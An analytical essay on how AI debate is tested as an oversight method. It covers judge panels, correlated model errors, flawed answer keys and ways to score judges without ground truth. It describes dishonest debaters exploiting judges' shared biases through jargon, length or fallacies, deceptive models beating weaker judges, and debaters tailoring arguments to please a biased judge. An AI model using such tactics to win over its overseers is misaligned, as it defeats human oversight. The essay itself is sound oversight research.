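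Requiring panels to agree lowered accuracy most when the majority began with a true belief. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% for those panels and stayed at about 8% for panels with a false-belief majority. Part of the fall comes from scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and about 16 of the 386 never did. Overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a net loss of 19 correct panels. If most of the 16 had started with a majority for the right answer, the scoring rule could explain most of that loss. A developer might prefer a panel that fails to agree over one that agrees on a wrong answer, since disagreement is a sign that the claim needs more attention.

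Carro and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones when the judges are copies of one model. When three copies were free to disagree, 29% of minority judges with true beliefs gave in, compared with 21% of those with false beliefs, although the judges with true beliefs had been more confident. If this difference were real, it would be a problem for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the researchers note that the models may have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more stubbornly.

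Discussion clearly helped only in the mixed panels. The accuracy of seven mixed judges rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), and judges in the minority were now more likely to give in if they held the false belief (28%) than if they held the true one (11%). Different models may catch each other's mistakes, but discussion may also have helped some of them abandon a role that they were playing badly. The false belief didn't take hold as well in the mixed panels, which were already more accurate than the copies before the debate, and models without an assigned belief knew most of the answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the demographic characteristics.

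### Why more copies add little

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, directly measured how often model judges make the same mistakes. Their judges compared the quality of two answers, a simpler task than judging a debate on a contested claim. They had the same model judge each pair several times, with some randomness in its output, and took the majority verdict.

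They describe shared mistakes with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if all the judges are always right or wrong together. Their formula gives each item its own chance q that a judge gets it right. Across items, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, most items are either easy for every judge or very hard for every judge, as in the example of a shared belief.

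Under this formula, three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% accuracy if ρ is 0, 61.8% if it is 0.3 and 60.3% if it is 0.7. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On this set, predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 8 points when they assumed unrelated errors and by less than 1 point when they included ρ.

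Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been unrelated. Yang and colleagues point out that these judges still shared the same instructions, and models from different companies may also learn from much of the same text. Different models may therefore share blind spots.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of models argue over their verdicts for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points when the smallest Qwen3 model argued with a much stronger one, but by 5 points or less between models of the same family or between two strong ones. This fits the idea that discussion helps when one judge knows more than another. But the evidence is weak because the software substituted a default verdict whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, and the researchers didn't record how often that happened.

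### The case for diverse juries

A debater trained to win may learn to exploit a judge's consistent weaknesses, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) found in an experiment that presentation alone can move people's verdicts, whether or not the side it favors is right.

According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Random errors partly cancel in a vote, but errors that all the judges share do not, so adding similar judges doesn't protect against shared errors. A debater who faces judges with different weaknesses has to find an argument that persuades most of them.

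There is good evidence that adding similar judges doesn't help much. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from using seven copies of a model instead of three, and the correlations Yang and colleagues found explain why. The evidence that diversity solves the problem is much weaker. It is mainly that mixed panels gained from discussion, which could have other explanations. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, although that is where the theory most clearly predicts a benefit. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries did vote, but they fell short of what independent judges would achieve.

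Judges on a panel also need to differ in the mistakes they tend to make. People in the human panels differed in background and often in general belief, but panels made up mostly of judges with false beliefs were usually wrong, because those beliefs all favored the same wrong answer.

Another limitation is that these experiments measure average accuracy, whereas Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst case. Suppose each of three judges is always wrong on 10% of claims, and these blind spots are unrelated. A majority is then wrong on only 2.8% of claims, a large improvement if the claims arrive at random. But a debater who can choose which disputed step the jury sees may look for one in that 2.8%. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, so the debaters could not search for claims that would fool the panel.

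## Who decides which answer counts as true?

In the COVID-19 debates, a judge's answer counted as right if it matched the label that graduate students had given the claim after comparing it with the summary of one journal article. Most of the labels are probably correct, partly because Rahman and colleagues kept only claims that looked easy to verify. But this selection also removed the questions that experts hadn't settled, and any remaining wrong labels could still favor one group of judges.

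### From a news story to a label

Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) built *Check-COVID*, the dataset behind these debates, from news paragraphs that linked to a journal article on coronaviruses. The paragraphs came from six outlets, including the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC. An annotator read each paragraph and the article's abstract, took or wrote a claim based on the paragraph, and then wrote a second claim that reversed the first. The annotator marked each claim as supported or refuted by the abstract and picked out the sentences that justified the label.

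One of the resulting claims is that there is little evidence that coughing can transmit diseases. Its label is "refuted", which becomes "false" in a true-or-false test. The main evidence for the label is a sentence from an abstract about influenza. When people had the flu, an average of 63% of the volume of the particles they coughed out was small enough to reach deep into another person's lungs.

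The label is surely right, but the evidence for it is indirect. The sentence is about particle size, not whether anyone caught the flu, and it concerns a different virus. The annotator had to fill in the rest from general knowledge, which is easy for a claim about coughing but harder for one about antibody levels in men and women.

Rahman and colleagues describe the labels as the result of expert verification. The annotators were eight graduate students, four in the life sciences and four in natural language processing. Wang and colleagues trained them, had a reviewer check each annotation until it met the requirements, and proofread every claim themselves. They didn't measure how often two annotators working separately would choose the same label, because each annotator wrote different claims.

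Most of the false claims reverse what a reputable outlet reported, so they differ from what skeptics say. Few people who distrust vaccines, for example, would insist that coughing doesn't spread disease. A judge who rejects such a claim may not have overcome any belief.

Reversing a claim can also leave traces in the wording. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to avoid words like "not", but about a third of the refuted claims contain "not" or "no", compared with about a tenth of the supported ones. Labeling every claim with either word false and every other claim true would give the right answer for about 61% of the supported and refuted claims. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 61 to 63% of the time before they heard from any AI. The researchers screened out claims whose style gave the answer away, though, so this rule may work less well on the 121 claims they kept.

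Check-COVID also has a third label, "not enough info", for 495 of its 1,504 claims. Wang and colleagues created these examples by pairing a claim with a sentence from the abstract that the annotator had *not* chosen as evidence, so a claim with this label may still be well established. The dataset does not mark which claims scientists disagree about.

### From a web search to a label

Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) used Google to collect more than 3,000 online claims about the climate for *CLIMATE-FEVER*, half from scientifically informed sources and half from skeptical ones. Climate scientists then voted on whether each claim was verifiable, not whether it was true. A claim counted as verifiable if it was one clear sentence and evidence could make an investigator more or less sure of it. The 1,535 claims that passed include the skeptical claim that droughts and floods have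 not changed since people began using fossil fuels.

A program searched Wikipedia for the five most relevant sentences, and four people marked each one as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. Each sentence got the label that the majority chose. One sentence, about research that found little change in drought over 60 years, supported the claim. Three others refuted it, although one was only about how hard it is to identify changes in floods and droughts. Because the sentences' labels conflicted, the claim was labeled "disputed".

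Annotators often disagreed at this step. Diggelmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was low, at 0.334. People with relevant expertise tended to agree more, as did a pair of annotators doing the task for the second time.

Under Diggelmann and colleagues' rule, a claim counts as "supported" if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it. A later paper, *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021), instead describes taking a majority vote over the five sentences. Applying both rules to four of Diggelmann and colleagues' examples gives different answers for three of them.

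| Claim | Sentences for, against, not enough information | Original rule | Majority of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droughts and floods have not changed since we began using fossil fuels | 1, 3, 1 | Disputed | Refuted |
| A paper concluded that urban heat caused half of the warming from 1980 to 2002 | 1, 0, 4 | Supported | Not enough information |
| Polar ice modestly receded for several years from 2005 | 0, 1, 4 | Refuted | Not enough information |
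| The 97% consensus on human-caused warming has been disproven | 0, 3, 2 | Refuted | Refuted |

The label on the polar ice claim looks like a mistake. The only sentence counted against it is a title about continued sea ice decline in 2005, which seems to confirm that the ice was receding. Perhaps the annotator objected to "modestly" or to "beginning in 2005". Diggelmann and colleagues list only one vote on this claim, so no other annotator could overrule it.

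The urban heat claim is fairly labeled "supported" because the paper did reach that conclusion, but the label doesn't mean the paper was right. A skeptical judge could answer "true" because they agree with the paper, while a mainstream judge could answer "false" because they reject its conclusion. The answer key would then mark the mainstream judge wrong for misreading the question.

Of the claims, 655 were supported, 253 were refuted, 153 were disputed and 474 lacked enough information. The last two groups, about 41% of the total, had no verdict that a true-or-false test could use, and the researchers in the 2021 paper dropped such claims from their two-way test. Among the claims with a verdict, 72% were supported, which helps explain why Rahman and colleagues' climate set had four times as many true claims as false ones.

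Diggelmann and colleagues write that "it is impossible to assign a final verdict", because evidence can at best refute a claim. They say they labeled whole claims only to test a baseline program, so using those labels to mark human judges right or wrong goes beyond that purpose.

### What the filter removed

Rahman and colleagues first had GPT-4o filter the Check-COVID claims using the six criteria described earlier. They told it to remove, among other things, facts that were true in 2019 or 2020 but might not be now. The researchers then reviewed the remaining claims by hand and kept 121, or about one in eight if they started with all 1,009 supported or refuted claims.

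Each criterion makes sense for an experiment that needs an answer key, but together they exclude much of what people argued about during the pandemic. For example, Rahman and colleagues used a survey to classify judges as skeptical, partly for believing that the virus was man-made, but a claim about the virus's origin would probably fail the filter because no source settles it. The experiment can therefore show whether debate helps people with that belief judge other claims, but not whether it helps people think about the virus's origin.

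Some claims that passed are still awkward to score. One is that infected people who don't feel ill "may" carry as much virus as those with symptoms. This is true if it happens at all, so almost no evidence could show it to be false. Another is that COVID-19 has no niche that depends on humidity or temperature. A judge could reasonably ask how strong the weather's effect would have to be to make the claim false.

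GPT-4o also wrote the arguments in the debates and consultancies. It filtered the claims without seeing their labels or articles, so it had to rely on its training to judge whether each claim was checkable and still current. If it wrongly classified an open question as settled, the claim could stay in the set, and two copies of the model with the same misconception would then debate it.

GPT-4o's double role could make debate look better or worse. It may have dropped claims it had little information about, which would remove topics that the debaters would argue badly. But it kept claims whose false versions it judged plausible, and it can probably argue well for those false versions, which would help the dishonest debater.

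The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable than the accuracy figures, because both formats used the same model and the same pool of claims. But the gap might differ if other models debated claims that GPT-4o rejected. Researchers could easily test this by having doctors or a different model repeat the filtering, then comparing results on the claims that only one filter kept.

### When official advice changes

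On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through contact and through larger droplets, which fall to the ground quickly. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported a call for health authorities to take airborne transmission seriously. The WHO then accepted that it couldn't rule out such transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. In April 2021, it revised its public guidance to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling small particles that stay in the air, and by the end of that year it was using the word "airborne".

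If an experimenter had run a debate in April 2020 on whether the COVID-19 virus is airborne, with the WHO's advice as the answer key, an honest debater might have convinced a judge that it is by explaining how small particles behave in a closed room. The experimenter would have recorded the judge's change of mind as harmful, but by 2022 it would have counted as beneficial.

The date criterion is meant to remove cases like this one, which makes the answer key more reliable. It also removes the cases where debate could be most valuable, when an official body is wrong and someone with good evidence is trying to point it out. An experiment on settled claims mostly tests whether debate can persuade people of the accepted answer.

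The filter didn't catch everything. One of the 121 claims is that "stealth transmissions" play only a minor role in the spread of COVID-19. On 8 June 2020, a WHO official said that it seemed rare for people without symptoms to pass on the virus. After an outcry, the WHO said the next day that much was still unknown. Part of the confusion was about people who haven't developed symptoms yet, and the claim's wording doesn't make clear whether transmission from them counts as "stealth".

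Wang and colleagues write that the results of fact-checking depend entirely on the source of truth. Check-COVID uses journal articles instead of official advice. This gives it some protection from official errors, since many scientists had published on airborne transmission before the WHO changed its position. But articles can be wrong too. In March 2020, a small French study reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus from patients. Large trials later found no benefit for hospitalized patients, and the journal retracted the French study in 2024. An annotator who relied on that study's abstract alone could have labeled the drug effective.

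### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

Critics have long questioned whether fact-checking produces facts. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers have no consistent way of choosing which statements to check. They also objected that fact-checkers give a single rating to statements containing several facts, and rate predictions and claims about causes as if they could look up the answers.

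Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that different fact-checking organizations reached very similar verdicts, which would be surprising if their methods were arbitrary. Uscinski answered that fact-checkers might agree just because they share the same politics. He is right that agreement alone doesn't show accuracy, but disagreement would be strong evidence against the labels, so agreement is still worth measuring.

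Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false".

A larger 2023 study by Sian Lee and colleagues found more agreement between fact-checkers. Of 749 claims rated by both PolitiFact and Snopes, another fact-checking website, about 70% received exactly matching ratings. After adjusting for small differences between the two rating scales, the researchers found only one conflict. However, claims that two organizations both choose to check may be unusually clear, such as viral hoaxes. The adjustment also removes some of the disagreement about partly true statements that interested Lim.

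These results support Rahman and colleagues' choice to use claims with clear answers. They also suggest that the labels would get worse if researchers extended the experiment to more ambiguous claims. Politicians and campaigners often make partly true statements, and a judge who answers "false" to a half-true statement hasn't clearly made a mistake. Researchers could instead let judges rate claims on a scale, and score those ratings against the range that fact-checkers give.

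### What wrong labels do to the results

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are random. A judge who is truly right a share a of the time scores a point when both the judge and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e).

The constant term e, the share of labels that are wrong, is the same for debate and consultancy, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured gap of 10.1 points is 90% of the true gap, which is about 11.2 points.

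| | As measured | If 5% of labels are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate | 70.1% | 72.3% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 60.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Gap, in points | 10.1 | 11.2 | 12.6 |

Random errors in the labels make debate look slightly less useful than it is, because on average they shrink a real difference and don't create one where none exists. They also have little effect on the break-even point for a single advisor, which rises from about 70% to 73% when 5% of the labels are wrong.

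Errors that favor the consensus are more troublesome because they make skeptical judges look worse than they are. In this invented example, 5% of the labels are again wrong, but this time the wrong label is always the answer that mainstream judges tend to prefer. On those claims, 80% of mainstream judges and 40% of skeptical judges choose the labeled answer. The mainstream judges score 80% when they should score 20%, which raises their overall accuracy by 3 points. The skeptical judges score 40% when they should score 60%, which lowers theirs by 1 point.

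The labels then create a 4-point advantage for the mainstream judges. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, mainstream judges were only about 2 points more accurate than skeptical judges, both before and after the debates, so a handful of slanted labels could reverse which group scored higher. Slanted labels would also distort the count of judges who switched to the correct answer, because a skeptical judge who gave up a correct answer on one of these claims would count as a success for debate.

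The labels may be slanted against skeptics. Wang and colleagues note that most of their news sources lean left, and the false claims are reversals of what those sources reported. If an outlet and the article it cited were both wrong, the outlet's version would be labeled true and its reversal false. The slant needn't be large, though, because an early article can also be wrong in the skeptics' favor, as the hydroxychloroquine study shows.

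Five percent of 121 claims is only about six. A few specialists could recheck the whole set without seeing the existing labels and mark the claims on which they disagree with each other. Rahman and colleagues could then leave out the doubtful claims and see whether the gap between debate and consultancy, and the small one between mainstream and skeptical judges, stay the same. The debates could also help find doubtful claims, since a label is worth rechecking if thoughtful judges from both groups repeatedly decide against it.

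## How could debate be tested on questions that experts cannot settle?

Rechecking the labels would catch careless mistakes, but not a mistake that most experts share. That matters because debate was intended to work for AI systems that know more than any expert. The best substitute for expert opinion is probably an outcome that becomes known after the debate, such as whether a forecast comes true or a published study replicates. Other methods measure whether judges agree, answer honestly or find a debater persuasive, and judges can do any of these while being wrong.

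### Experts as a ceiling

An answer key taken from official advice can mark a correct change of mind as harmful, as the dispute over airborne transmission showed. An answer key based on expert consensus can have the same problem. If experts are right about 90% of the claims in a test, a judge who always agrees with them scores 100%, while a judge who is right about everything scores 90%. A debate format that led judges to defer to experts would then score higher than one that led them to the truth. Unlike random labeling errors, errors that judges share with the experts can reverse which of two formats scores higher.

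Errors in the experts' answer key matter more as AI improves. A system less reliable than the experts will seldom be right where they are wrong, so these errors do little harm. A more reliable system is most helpful when it is right and the experts are wrong, but the key marks those answers as failures.

### Sandwiching

One approach is to simulate the problem with questions that experts can answer but the judges cannot. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the AI without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

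Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version in which people chatted with a single AI assistant. One group answered exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. An existing answer key replaced the experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

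| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but the experiment had only four people per group and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues had removed the best performer from each original group of five, because those two people beat the model without help. They also told participants the right answer after each question, to show them which ways of questioning the model worked. Researchers couldn't give this feedback on questions that experts haven't settled.

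The participants also misjudged their own reliability. When the group's combined confidence in its exam answers reached the maximum of 99%, only 81% of those answers were right. An answer key revealed this overconfidence, but an overseer would have no key to detect it on questions beyond the experts' knowledge.

Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment has the same structure, with Check-COVID labels in place of the experts. Applying its result to questions that experts can't answer assumes that debate still works when nobody has the missing knowledge. Researchers could test part of this assumption by showing the same medical debates to school leavers, medical students and general practitioners, and having specialists score their judgments. If debate helped the students much less than the practitioners, there would be little reason to expect it to help people judge questions far beyond their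 own knowledge.

On contested claims, skeptical judges may also distrust the experts who supply the answers. A good score on a sandwiching test might therefore reassure a developer without persuading anyone who doubts those experts.

### Questions that settle themselves

Skeptics and mainstream judges can more easily accept an answer settled by later events. Two debaters could argue about whether a country will have more measles cases next year than this year, and the judge would give a probability before and after the debate. The experimenter would then wait for the case figures. The debaters can't have learned the outcome in training because it hasn't happened yet.

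The closest experiment is in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), which used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Language models in groups of three each made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then made a second forecast. No model had to defend a side, and there was no judge.

Schneider and Schramm scored the middle forecast of each group by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. When the three models came from different companies and had the same background information, the loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481 (p = .017). When they were three copies of one model, it rose from 0.525 to 0.545, which could easily be chance. Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons and didn't correct for this. The simplest correction would raise the p-value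 for different models to about .07.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that copies of one model gain from discussion. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof by Choi and colleagues that, under one mathematical model of belief, agents who all have the same information don't become more accurate on average by talking. The result is less discouraging for debate, because the judge starts out knowing less than the debaters. But it suggests that two copies will seldom take a judge beyond what the model could work out alone.

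Testing debate on forecasts takes many questions, because a better forecast can still score worse by chance. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and a debate moves the judge from 50% to the ideal answer of 70%. The judge's average Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.21. But the penalty rises by 0.24 on the 30% of questions where the event doesn't happen, so an experimenter would need about 165 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the judge had started at 60%, the improvement would be only 0.01, and detecting it would take about 660 questions. Many contested questions are also related, so the experimenter would need even more of them. For example, one unusually warm year would affect dozens of climate forecasts.

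Waiting for answers also limits the topics to questions that will be settled, such as how many measles cases there will be next year. We may never learn the origin of the COVID-19 virus. People can also accept a forecast's outcome without changing their general belief.

Repeating a published study can provide another kind of later answer. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used such repeats to check models' results, though not in a debate. It had models answer in place of the human participants in well-known studies, then compared their results with those other researchers got when they repeated the studies with people. The models mostly failed to reproduce findings that had failed to replicate with people, and reproduced some of those that had held up.

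In a debate version, one AI would argue that a new finding will hold up and the other that it won't, before anyone repeats the study. The repeat may then contradict the expert view published in the journal. The claim that people who are good with numbers are more biased by their politics would have suited this test in 2018, before several teams failed to reproduce it. But a repeat study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect misses it one time in five, so a judge who correctly backed the original finding would sometimes be marked wrong.

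### Agreement between judges who began opposed

If a question can't be settled soon, an experimenter could measure whether judges who started on opposite sides end up agreeing. This measure is attractive because opposing biases should push judges apart, and only something both sides find convincing should bring them together.

But agreement rises by the same amount whichever group of judges moves toward the other. Suppose 80% of mainstream judges and 20% of skeptical judges think a claim is true. If we pick one judge at random from each group, they agree 32% of the time. A debate that brings the skeptical judges up to 80% raises this to 68%, and so does a debate that brings the mainstream judges down to 20%.

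Agreement between judges is useful evidence if we already know that they are right more often than wrong and that their mistakes are unrelated. After the COVID-19 debates, mainstream and skeptical judges were each right about 70% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a skeptical one would agree on 58% of claims and be right on about 85% of those. But on a new kind of question, nobody knows whether either condition holds.

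The main danger is that a skilled debater could lead mainstream and skeptical judges to the same false answer by exploiting a weakness they share. Jargon or length, for example, could sway judges whether or not they trust vaccines. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding jargon, length or fallacies, or by making early information stick. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over true and false accusations. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary arguments may have less effect.

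The same method could detect whether style sways judges, without an answer key. An experimenter could give half the judges a debate with one side wordy and full of jargon, and the other half the same debate with those features on the other side. If the verdict changes when the style switches sides, at least one group has reached the wrong answer. Failing this test would show that judges are unreliable, though judges who pass could still be wrong.

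### Rewards for answers that nobody can check

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody knows the truth. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The score is

log(actual share / average predicted share),

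where the average is a geometric mean, and a second score rewards people for predicting accurately.

The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose debate judges all start out 20% sure that a claim is true. They all expect that 40% of judges will answer "true" after the debate if the claim is true, and 10% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a judge who finds the case for "true" convincing becomes 50% sure and expects 25% of the others to answer "true". A judge who doesn't find it convincing drops to 14% and expects 14% of the others to answer "true".

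| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judges who answer "true" | 40% | 10% |
| Average prediction of that share | 18% | 15% |
| Score for answering "true" | +0.81 | −0.41 |
| Score for answering "false" | −0.30 | +0.06 |

A majority vote would give "false" in both cases, but the answer that is more common than predicted is the right one each time. Judges also expect to score higher by answering honestly. A convinced judge, who thinks the two columns equally likely, expects to score +0.20 for answering "true" and −0.12 for answering "false". An unconvinced judge expects −0.24 for "true" and +0.01 for "false".

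Prelec's rule rewards honest answers, which may still be false. In 2017, he, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to find correct answers by picking the answer that is more common than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say "yes" and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no", but they also expect most people to say "yes". "No" is therefore more common than predicted, even when most people say "yes".

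The rule assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, including the same expectations about how others will answer, and differs only in the evidence they have seen. Judges of contested claims don't meet this assumption. Suppose 30% of judges reject a claim because of their general beliefs. They expect 20% of judges to reject it, and the other judges expect 10%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 12%, so rejecting the claim is much more common than predicted. The rule gives the skeptics a score of +0.89 for this, whether or not the claim is true.

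*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied a related method, peer prediction, to language models. A separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another model's answer. The model that wrote the second answer scores the logarithm of the later estimate divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, for example, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an informed, honest answer helps predict what others will say.

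The researchers compared peer prediction with a model acting as an ordinary judge. The judge did worse than random guessing when it faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction worked even when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. The researchers also used scores from a tiny model to help retrain a larger one they had made deceptive, which restored most of its lost truthfulness.

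Qiu and colleagues relax Prelec's kind of assumption by proving that honesty is still approximately the best strategy when people's starting beliefs differ, provided the group is large and varied enough. The required size depends on how strongly one person's answer can bear on another's (I₀) and how far starting beliefs can diverge (L₀). With two possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, their formula gives about 1,300 participants and as many predicting models. This size is sufficient for the guarantee, so smaller groups may be enough. But honest answers can still be wrong, since people who sincerely share a misconception also predict one another well.

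Nobody seems to have used either rule in a judged debate, although judges would only have to answer one more question, about what they expect others to answer. A sensible first trial would use settled claims, like those Rahman and colleagues used, to see whether the answer that is more common than predicted is correct more often than the majority's answer. The recent debate experiments, including Liu and colleagues' and Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, all score judges against an answer the researchers fixed beforehand.

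### Win rates on moral questions

Some questions may have no true answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They started with 300 questions, asked four models for their views several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently.

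In some debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description to clash with the model's own view. For instance, a model that valued duty above retribution read that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that suited the description, and seldom switched without one. But only the debaters saw the description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to please a biased judge, but it did not test whether this works.

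With no right answers to count, the researchers used win rates, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side. They also used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3, which predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates. It won 80%. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it. But another model, GPT-5, judged the arguments debaters made against their own views to be clearer, more relevant and better supported.

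The 2025 paper presents the higher ratings as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' views. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge considered each question 24 times, with different debaters and orders, and gave its more common answer 84.5% of the time. A judge tossing a coin would do so about 58% of the time. Some of the questions were easy, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam. If all the models had learned that cheating is wrong, the debater who sincerely opposed cheating would have won without arguing better. Carro and colleagues accept that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

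Win rates can show which debater is more persuasive and whether the format is fair. When models took turns, the judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing, which is a flaw in the format whatever the right answer is. But win rates can't show whether the winning side deserved to win. For moral questions, it might be better to test whether judges' choices fit the principles they stated beforehand, as Sniderman and Theriault did with people who heard both sides of a political issue.

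### How a layperson chooses between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree. They are the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each one, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, whether the expert has interests or biases that could affect their view, and how often the expert has been right before.

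An AI debate between two copies of a model removes most of this evidence. The debaters have the same competence and record, and both argue to win. Quoted sources can show what other experts think, but the debaters choose which ones to quote. The judge therefore depends mainly on the arguments, and Goldman explains why those are hard for a layperson to use. Some statements are *esoteric*, meaning only a specialist can check them, such as a claim about how antibodies bind to a virus.

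Goldman thinks a layperson who can't follow every point of a debate can still learn from it indirectly. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other has no reply, this suggests the first knows more. He recognizes that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect skill at debating, and Liu and colleagues' results support that concern. Two copies of a model should at least be equally fluent, so a judge may learn more from a failure to reply when they debate than when two people do.

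Goldman also warns against simply counting experts. If a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The number of experts matters only to the extent that some of them would have disagreed if the claim had been false. A debater can therefore legitimately challenge a consensus by showing that most of the experts relied on one early study. An honest defender of the consensus can show, for example, that separate teams using different methods reached the same result.

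Of Goldman's five sources of evidence for judging experts, past record is the most useful for testing debate, because a layperson can sometimes check it. In Goldman's example, few people can check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens. A debate format could build a record if its judges did well on hundreds of forecasts of measles cases and of whether studies would replicate, before anyone relied on it for the origin of a virus. That record would be weaker evidence on questions unlike those used to build it.
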